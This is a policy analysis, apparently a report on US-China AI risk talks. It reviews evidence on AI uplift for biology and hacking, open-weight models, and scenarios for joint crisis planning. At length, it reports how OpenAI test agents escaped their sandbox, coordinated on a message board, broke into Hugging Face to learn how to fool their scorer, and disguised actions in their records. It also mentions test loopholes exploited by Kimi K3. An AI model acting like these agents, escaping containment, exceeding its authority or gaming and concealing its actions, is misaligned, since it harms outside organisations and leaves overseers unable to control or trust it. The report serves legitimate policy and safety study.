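*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them. Nearly 90 percent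 of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Making a virus takes more than answering questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial they ran in a real laboratory in summer 2025. The participants were 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with equipment and an inventory of materials but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models with the safety filters switched off.

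Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error was again wide and included the possibility of no benefit.

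A lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through hands-on work, is a comforting but incomplete explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 percent) finished. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on step was as high as 41 percent. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

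The researchers, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, acknowledge that those who chose badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. SecureBio staff also helped to write Zhang's study. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. These are informed judgements from people who share a view of the danger. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would provide better evidence than any of these judgements.

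#### Developers' own assessments

Developers have seen a similar split. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including a controlled trial in which uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. An Anthropic laboratory pilot with eight people found no evidence of uplift from an earlier model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of bioweapons planning contributed to its decision to rate Opus 4 at AI Safety Level 3, which requires stronger safeguards. The rating is a precaution and does not mean Anthropic had shown that a novice could build a weapon with the model.

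*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that another developer, Reflection, ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial tested a narrower question, whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, already could. Graders checked the plans against 14 features that a workable protocol should have. The trial was too small for statistical significance, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The choice of comparison still matters because it leaves out help that an existing model already gives. If every developer compared its new model only with the latest release, each increase could look harmless while the total help available kept growing.

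Shanghai AI Lab has tested how well models diagnose faults in laboratory protocols, what they know about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refuse to share that knowledge. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most of the models they tested had crossed the yellow line, their early-warning threshold, for biological and chemical risks, but said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study. The lab's February 2026 update retested hacking and four other dangers but not biology. American and Chinese officials who wanted to compare results on biology would therefore be using Chinese figures for models more than a year old.

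#### Trained scientists

People with some training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users as scientists. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that one had asked for help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

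A secret weapons programme would not usually begin with a grant application, and much legitimate research resembles these cases. But they are why the biological scenario includes a member with a degree. They also raise doubt about calling the danger "non-state". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work.

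### How well models can hack

In its February 2026 update, Shanghai AI Lab found that models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult hacking exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning. The lab stopped adding models on 31 January, and its conclusion was out of date ten weeks later.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and instructs AI models to break into them. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI expects this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model also solved 73 percent of separate expert-level exercises that no model could solve before April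 2025. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, but a later version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a hardened network with no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models captured it in every run they completed. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

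| Model | Network | Complete captures | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

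The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A gang using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would face its safeguards, and a well-run hospital would have staff watching for intruders. But many hospitals lack such staff, and a ransomware gang could easily afford $168.

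AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Tests on real software suggest some limits remain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" class.

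#### What criminals have done so far

Criminals have been slower to use these abilities than the test results might suggest. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with familiar tools (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both accounts can be true, since criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

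AI has plainly made attacks faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who used Claude in break-ins between December 2025 and August 2026. One went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The hospital scenario follows the same path, from a supplier to the organisations that depend on it, but these criminals stole data and threatened to publish it, and did not shut anything down. In one case they claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which comes closer to physical harm.

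NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency is campaigning for investment in security, so its forecast is partly an argument for spending, but the test results make it hard to dismiss.

### The seven criteria

| Criterion | Biological attack | Attack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Partly: good evidence for help with planning, weaker evidence for help in the laboratory | Yes: criminals already run AI agents against suppliers and their customers |
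| Catastrophic | Yes, if the virus spreads | Only if many hospitals fail for days |
| Shared | Yes | Mostly: each government may want to keep some flaws for its own hackers |
| Safe to discuss | In outline only | Yes, if nobody describes their own networks |
| Deliverable | Yes, with health and police officials present | Yes, with cybersecurity officials present |
| Observable | Partly | Partly |
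| Separable | Until someone proposes limits on open models | Until someone proposes limits on open models or rented chips |

A contagious virus could easily kill thousands of people in each country, but the evidence that AI would help a small group make one is incomplete. The evidence that AI helps hackers is much stronger, but most ransomware attacks cause only financial losses and disruption. The gang's code would have to reach hospitals across a whole country to meet the threshold of thousands of deaths or several days without hospital care. Drafters should ask hospital administrators whether one supplier's failure could disrupt hospitals nationwide.

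Biology is also harder to discuss safely. Delegates can refer to "a contagious virus" without naming one, since the name wouldn't affect the decisions they have to rehearse. They would need more care when comparing tests, which can also serve as instructions. In the hospital case, the sensitive details are mostly each country's own weaknesses, which officials can keep to themselves.

Each government can only partly observe the other's precautions. It can read the other's rules on DNA orders but learns little from them about whether companies comply. A third party accepted by both could place harmless test orders that screening should catch, then tell both governments how many got through. No similar check exists for software flaws that a government keeps secret.

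### States that hack and shelter hackers

The main objection to this starting point is that very few serious attackers may be truly non-state. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported the following month. The thieves prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool that belonged to Binance. They stole money as a criminal gang would, but according to the FBI they worked for a government. The United States also blamed North Korea for WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that disrupted hospitals in Britain and card payments at petrol stations in China.

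Russia, China and the United States all hack other countries for intelligence, and some governments tolerate criminals at home who attack only foreigners. AI makes it harder to tell state attacks from criminal ones. Investigators used to treat a complex, well-organised attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic reports that this no longer works because lone criminals now run campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In November 2025 the company described largely autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored group, and by September 2026 it was seeing the same approach from every class of attacker it investigated.

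Drafters can test how much the attacker's identity matters by changing the attacker in the hospital scenario and seeing which decisions change. If one of the two governments protected the gang, or the gang worked for a third government, a warning about the flaw would be just as useful, because hospitals in both countries would still need to know which software was failing. A promise to shut down the attackers' servers would be much less useful, because the protecting government might stall. And if the attackers were North Korean, Beijing would have to choose between its new arrangement with Washington and an old ally.

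The blurred line between state and criminal attackers therefore weakens promises to catch attackers more than promises to protect victims. Xiao's protected categories are less affected because "nobody may disable hospitals" covers a spy, a gang and a gang that works for spies. But she wants the lists to be voluntary, and a government that broke one could deny it, as with the 2015 pledge on trade secrets. Unlike that pledge, her proposal doesn't depend on the attacker's motive, though it would still depend on showing who was responsible.

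A state sponsor changes the biological scenario less, because neither country could reliably confine a contagious virus to the other's population. Even a hostile government therefore has reason to stop such an attack. But if Weber is right about the cases that Anthropic found, checks on suspicious customers may miss the most capable attackers, who would have real laboratories and plausible research programmes.

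### The dispute over open-weight models

Concern about misuse soon leads to open-weight models, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open. When the talks reach these models, a subject that seems neutral begins to favour one side.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could hack about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and ban criminals, but no developer can do this when people run their own copies of an open model. Open models are also cheap. One long attack run cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model didn't get as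 far.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a short time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. If the same lag held for Mythos, open models with similar abilities would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this because Mythos was an unusually large jump, so open developers might take longer to match it.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company withdrew the model it had just released to the public. An order like that would not have worked on an open model.

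The case for open models is also strong. AISI notes that hospitals and companies can run them privately without sending data to the developer, that nobody can change or withdraw them without warning, and that safety researchers need access to a model's parameters for some of their work. Criminals also use closed models. The ShinyHunters affiliates were using Claude, partly through stolen access keys. The NCSC blames the recent rise in attacks partly on cheap open models and partly on the illegal resale of access to closed ones.

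The United States cannot consistently demand that China restrict its open models. It places no restrictions on its own, and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praised them for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on open models as an indirect way to hold back Chinese AI. They would keep such pressure out of the talks but include joint work on making open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem.

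#### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese company Moonshot has already tried one solution, removing cyberattack material from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the parameters on 4 November. According to The Next Web, removing the material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model.

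Chinese officials could cite these numbers as evidence that a leading company accepted a weaker product for safety without a demand from abroad. American officials could reply that the precaution barely worked, probably because much of hacking is ordinary software skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for legitimate programmers. Leaving material out of training should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. But someone with the model's parameters can still try to teach it what was left out.

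The delegations could learn more from Moonshot's engineers than from arguing about whether companies should release open models. They could ask what the company removed, what else the model lost, and how much training it takes to restore the missing skill. An American developer could present the same results for its own open model, so that the exchange doesn't become an inspection of Chinese companies. Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but the most sensitive parts of that discussion should be limited to a few trusted experts.

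### Actions within reach

The two governments could take several precautions without deciding who counts as a non-state actor or settling the argument over open models.

| Action | Who would carry it out | What the other government would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Require DNA suppliers to check orders and customers | Health or science ministries | The published rule and the results of agreed test orders |
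| Pass on the details of refused orders that look dangerous | Police or health agencies | Whether warnings arrive |
| Warn a named contact about flaws in agreed hospital and banking software | Cybersecurity agencies | The warnings sent, but not the flaws kept back |
| Shut down attacking servers on request | Police and network regulators | Whether the traffic stops, and how soon |
| Publish the tests that developers should run before releasing a model | Standards agencies | The published tests |

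DNA screening should come early on the agenda because an attacker needs physical material whichever AI model it uses and however good the model's advice. Suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Gounder argues that Anthropic's cases exposed gaps in American screening and that there are no legal guardrails against such misuse of AI, so Washington would have to address these problems before it could ask much of Beijing. A buyer refused in one country can try a supplier in the other, and only an exchange of warnings would catch that. Suppliers will be reluctant to name customers who may be innocent, so the two governments could limit the exchange to orders that a human expert has reviewed and still considers alarming.

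Warnings about software have to be selective for a different reason, which is the number of flaws. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update. According to Martin, more than a thousand were fixed in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If a government forwarded every flaw, the few warnings that mattered would be hard to find. Each government could instead report only flaws that criminals are already exploiting in software on the agreed list. This promise would also be easier to keep, because a flaw that a gang has begun to use is less useful to an intelligence agency that hoped to keep it secret.

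## An AI agent that escapes control and crosses a border

AI agents could also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. Developers test how well a new model can hack by having it attack practice targets, and an agent that escaped the test environment would still have those skills. If it damaged computers in another country, the damage would look to that country's government like a deliberate attack.

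### The scenario

> An American developer sets thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises to see what its unreleased model can do. Some of the exercises have no solution, and agents stuck on those get out of the test environment and search the internet for anything that might help them pass. On a Saturday they break into a Chinese cloud company that hosts similar exercises. They find passwords there that also open the systems of the company's customers, including a firm that keeps patient records for hospitals across China. The agents have no use for the records, but hundreds of agents search the firm's computers at once, and on Sunday the computers fail. Hospitals turn patients away for days, and some of the patients die. Chinese investigators see what looks like a large, coordinated attack from the United States, and the developer doesn't yet know that its agents have escaped.

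| Day | What the governments learn | Beijing decides | Washington decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Beijing learns that the attack is coming from American servers | Whether to ask Washington about it before accusing anyone | Nothing yet |
| Monday | Beijing asks whether an American agency is responsible | Whether to cut off American traffic or strike back | Whether to deny it at once or first tell developers to check their tests |
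| Wednesday | The developer finds its agents and stops them | Whether to hold back while Washington investigates | Whether to tell Beijing before the company understands what happened |
| Friday | Washington says the attack was an accident | Whether to believe it, and what proof to ask for | Which of the company's records to hand over |

The drafters should also write a version in which a Chinese developer's agents disable American hospitals, to check whether either delegation's answers depend on which country's company is at fault.

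### The Hugging Face break-in

Much of this scenario has already happened inside one country. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. An agent passes an exercise by breaking into software and retrieving a hidden string of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests without the full safeguards of its public products to see what the models could do. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

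OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed. The agents found one another, set up a message board and began to divide the work. Of the exercises they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

OpenAI invited METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. About 700 of those that did joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than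 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

#### Why the agents did it

Early reports said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. After studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents could already work out their flags, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

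Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then joined in because it might help the others. One paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some refused, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not question the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. A model's written reasoning is good but not conclusive evidence of its motive.

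#### How it ended

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI-assisted alarm system and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It told the public three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models or software it distributes. It could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but it did not know which model powered them or who had sent them.

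Meanwhile, the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. The next day, OpenAI linked the agents to the incident at Hugging Face, and on 21 July it publicly disclosed its role.

Hugging Face reports using the Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack, but doesn't credit it with detecting or stopping anything, although Xiao wrote that it helped to contain the intrusion. Investigators at Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own computers, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of days.

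Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of this tool. This is a fair warning against judging models only by nationality. But the model helped Hugging Face because the company could run it itself and because it answered the company's questions, so an equally good American open-weight model would have done as well.

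### Other incidents

The same OpenAI agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. They only read data in two of the accounts, but used a third for storage and the fourth as a base for further activity. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

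Anthropic's internal models had also hacked outside sites. According to METR's summary in The Decoder, the company has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. One badly designed test could explain a single break-in, but it is a much less likely explanation for reports from several developers.

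### From speculative to foreseeable

By the end of 2026, most of the steps in this scenario had a precedent, although a sceptical official could have called it science fiction at the start of the year.

| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Agents get out of a test | OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases |
| They break into another organisation | Hugging Face and other services |
| They cause damage without aiming to | In early July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services |
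| The victim is in the other country | None in the published cases |
| The victim cannot identify the attacker | Hugging Face learned who it was only when OpenAI told it |
| A government takes the accident for a state attack | None in the published cases |

The agents would have needed no new ability to cross a border. They chose Hugging Face because they thought it held something useful, and they would have had the same reason to attack a Chinese site that held it.

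The incident is much weaker evidence for larger catastrophes, such as an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's reach and resists being shut down. The July agents were trying to pass a test. Their attack faded when many of their runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI could begin shutting down the rest once it realised what they were doing. Some tampered with the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make this model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same tests. That figure comes from the company's own experiment, but it suggests that the scenario is more plausible in internal testing than in ordinary use.

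If agents built on OpenAI's newest models escaped, they could do more damage before anyone noticed, even if they were only pursuing a better score. The AI Security Institute's results showed that these models hack far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Xiao argues that a government that already distrusted the other side would easily mistake an AI system's unintended cyber operation for a hostile act. The government might also have to decide how to respond before its investigators could find the cause.

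The July timeline supports her. It took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that OpenAI's agents were responsible, even though both companies are American and neither had to worry that the other was preparing for war. If the victim had been Chinese and Beijing had asked on 16 July whether Americans were behind the attack, Washington could have mistakenly denied it in good faith.

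Early denials would therefore be worth little, even between governments that trusted each other. Washington would do better to reply that it knew of no American involvement and was asking its developers to check. That answer would be accurate, and Beijing could follow up on it.

Washington would still depend on companies whose own staff may not have put the facts together. OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed. Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about AI risks but governments have to manage the crises.

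Proving that an attack was an accident may be just as hard. The obvious evidence is the developer's record of what its agents did, but METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained actions that an agent had disguised. All the examples it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed cleverer ones. A Chinese investigator who received such records could reasonably question whether the agents or the Americans had altered anything else.

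The agents' written reasoning might be more convincing. METR found that the agents showed little interest in disguising it, and they plainly stated their doubts about the attack there. But OpenAI treats this reasoning as commercially sensitive and allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts.

### What Chinese experts and officials mean by "loss of control"

American attendees at Geneva in 2024 got the impression that Chinese officials considered runaway AI an academic worry. But Chinese official texts took it seriously well before the Hugging Face break-in. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, did not rule out a future AI system that suddenly becomes more intelligent, copies itself, gathers resources and competes with people for control.

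Xi Jinping raised loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies. In July he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a research institute's collection of statements meant to demonstrate that China wants to cooperate. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists published by Stanford University, this was Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. Framework 3.0 followed in September, with an English edition. It warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, and of the possibility that this could exceed human control, as reported by Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

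The change in language is clear, but it doesn't show whether Chinese officials have changed their minds or only what they are willing to say. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". DigiChina doubts that Xi's words show concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match its builders' goals.

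He may have meant something else, because the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, has many definitions. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has made this point, according to the Center for American Progress. The most careful attempt to define the term is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military-law scholar Li Qiang. Li found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature, so he proposed that control is lost when a system fails to operate in line with human objectives, *or* when people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The table lists these two senses alongside others in use.

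| What "loss of control" can mean | Where it appears | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A system does not do what people intended | CISS glossary | Yes |
| People cannot effectively supervise a system or intervene | CISS glossary | Yes, until OpenAI understood what was happening |
| An agent leaves its set course, with unpredictable physical results | A 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agents | It left its course, but the known damage was digital |
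| A self-aware system gathers resources and competes with people for power | Framework 2.0 | The agents gathered access, but mainly to pass tests |
| Terrorists learn from AI how to make weapons of mass destruction | Framework 2.0 | No |
| A technology escapes political control or depends on foreign suppliers | Chinese policy on "controllability" | No |

American and Chinese delegations could easily agree to prevent "loss of control" while the Americans were thinking of runaway agents and the Chinese of terrorists. The two sides may also use different terms for similar work. Thorbecke relays Qian's argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in developing AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in other terms. The hospital scenario avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on terminology.

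#### Who would be responsible

Even if the two governments agreed on the facts, they could disagree about whether a state controlled the AI system. International lawyers have two tests for whether a state controls an armed group, and in his glossary Li also suggests applying them to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question.

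Nobody ordered the attack on the hospitals, so nobody had effective control of it. Under the broader test, a Chinese lawyer could argue that the developer trained the agents, equipped them and set them to hack. China would still have to link the developer, a private company, to the American government. That would be much easier if the agents had escaped from an evaluation the company was running for a security agency.

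### The seven criteria

| Criterion | Escaped agents |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Yes: only the border crossing and the government's mistake lack a precedent |
| Catastrophic | Only if essential services fail or a government retaliates |
| Shared | Yes |
| Safe to discuss | Mostly, with published reports and without details of how agents escape |
| Deliverable | Yes, if the officials present have authority over developers |
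| Observable | Partly: published rules and prompt warnings, but not how well a laboratory contains its agents |
| Separable | Until someone proposes slowing AI development |

The scenario's weak point is that it may not do enough harm to count as a catastrophe. The July break-in fell far short of that threshold, and most escapes would probably be just as limited. The hospital version reaches it only by assuming that many hospitals depend on one firm. An escape could also lead to catastrophe through retaliation, if a government struck back at the supposed attacker and turned an accident into a real conflict. An AI error inside a military system would leave that government even less time to think.

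Both governments plainly want to prevent such an escape. Each benefits from containing its own developers' agents, whatever the other does, because an escaped agent usually threatens its developer's own systems first. Warning the other government is more like a stag hunt, in which each side benefits from cooperating only if the other does too.

Before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The think tank considers this inadequate, and OpenAI's failure to act on its own early warning signs supports that view. Governments could instead require developers to monitor dangerous tests, give a named person the power to stop them, and report escapes to their own government within a set time.

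OpenAI now has a rule of this kind. When one of its monitoring systems raises the most serious type of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both governments adopted and published a similar rule, each could read the other's but would not know how well laboratories followed it.

### Reasons to leave it off the list

#### It is mostly about American laboratories

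The AI agents known to have escaped and harmed outsiders came from American companies. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the same risks. If it isn't, Beijing would be helping to solve someone else's problem by working on this scenario.

Beijing would still have a stake in this scenario as the possible victim. China may also soon be a source of such agents. Frontier Security found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year, according to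 China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such scores are weak evidence of how agents behave, but China's developers are also investing heavily in agents.

The imbalance could help at the start, because a list that opened with an American accident would be harder for Chinese officials to dismiss as a plan to contain China. American officials might well object to such a list, which is another reason to write the scenario so that the agent could escape from either country into the other.

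#### It invites demands to slow down

For now, neither government wants to discuss slowing AI development, though people who hear about the break-in may conclude, as the Center for American Progress did, that companies should slow down. Bessent has rejected a pause, and Beijing suspects that calls to slow down are meant to hold China back. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings event that arms control is the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. The chair could therefore limit the session to containing agents and handling an escape, which both delegations would probably support.

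#### Secrecy

A company that admits to an escape may lose customers and face legal trouble. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of the editing decisions in its report, though it stands by its conclusions. If even a friendly investigator has to consider this, a foreign government can't expect full candour. Neither government is likely to discuss an escape from a secret military or intelligence project at all.

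Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and the two build from there. This would work for past cases. But during an emergency, the useful facts would be new and embarrassing, and practice sharing old ones may not be enough to make a government disclose them.

### Opening with a technical briefing

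The Center for American Progress proposes beginning with an American briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. Its proposal draws on an argument by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. She thinks Washington can influence China a good deal if it will "just honestly show what we're observing" and how it is responding. She calls the break-in the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

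The briefing would carry little risk of leaks because so much has already been published. Its value would come from letting Chinese engineers ask which warnings OpenAI's staff missed, who had the authority to stop the tests, and why stopping them took so long. The briefers would have to refuse questions about how the agents got out or how to train agents to cooperate so well, because the answers could help someone repeat the attack.

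The discussion could then move to problems that developers in both countries face. Sheehan suggests exchanges on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, how to measure the risk of losing control, and how to test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. These exchanges could improve safety without binding either country.

The main danger is that American officials will disclose their own side's failures while Chinese diplomats disclose nothing. Washington could ask for a Chinese briefing in return, perhaps on what happened with Kimi K3, but it shouldn't make its own briefing conditional on one, because safer Chinese laboratories would benefit Americans even if Beijing shared nothing. Washington should insist on knowing who will attend, though, because giving a technical briefing to an audience without engineers would repeat the mistake made in Geneva.

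OpenAI knows the most about the incident but has a reputation to protect, so METR should also present its findings. Hugging Face should speak as well, because it was the victim, as a government under attack would be. The delegations could read Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, written before the company knew who had attacked it. Each could then say what it would have done that day if the victim had been one of its own hospitals and the traffic had come from the other country.

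## An AI error in a military crisis

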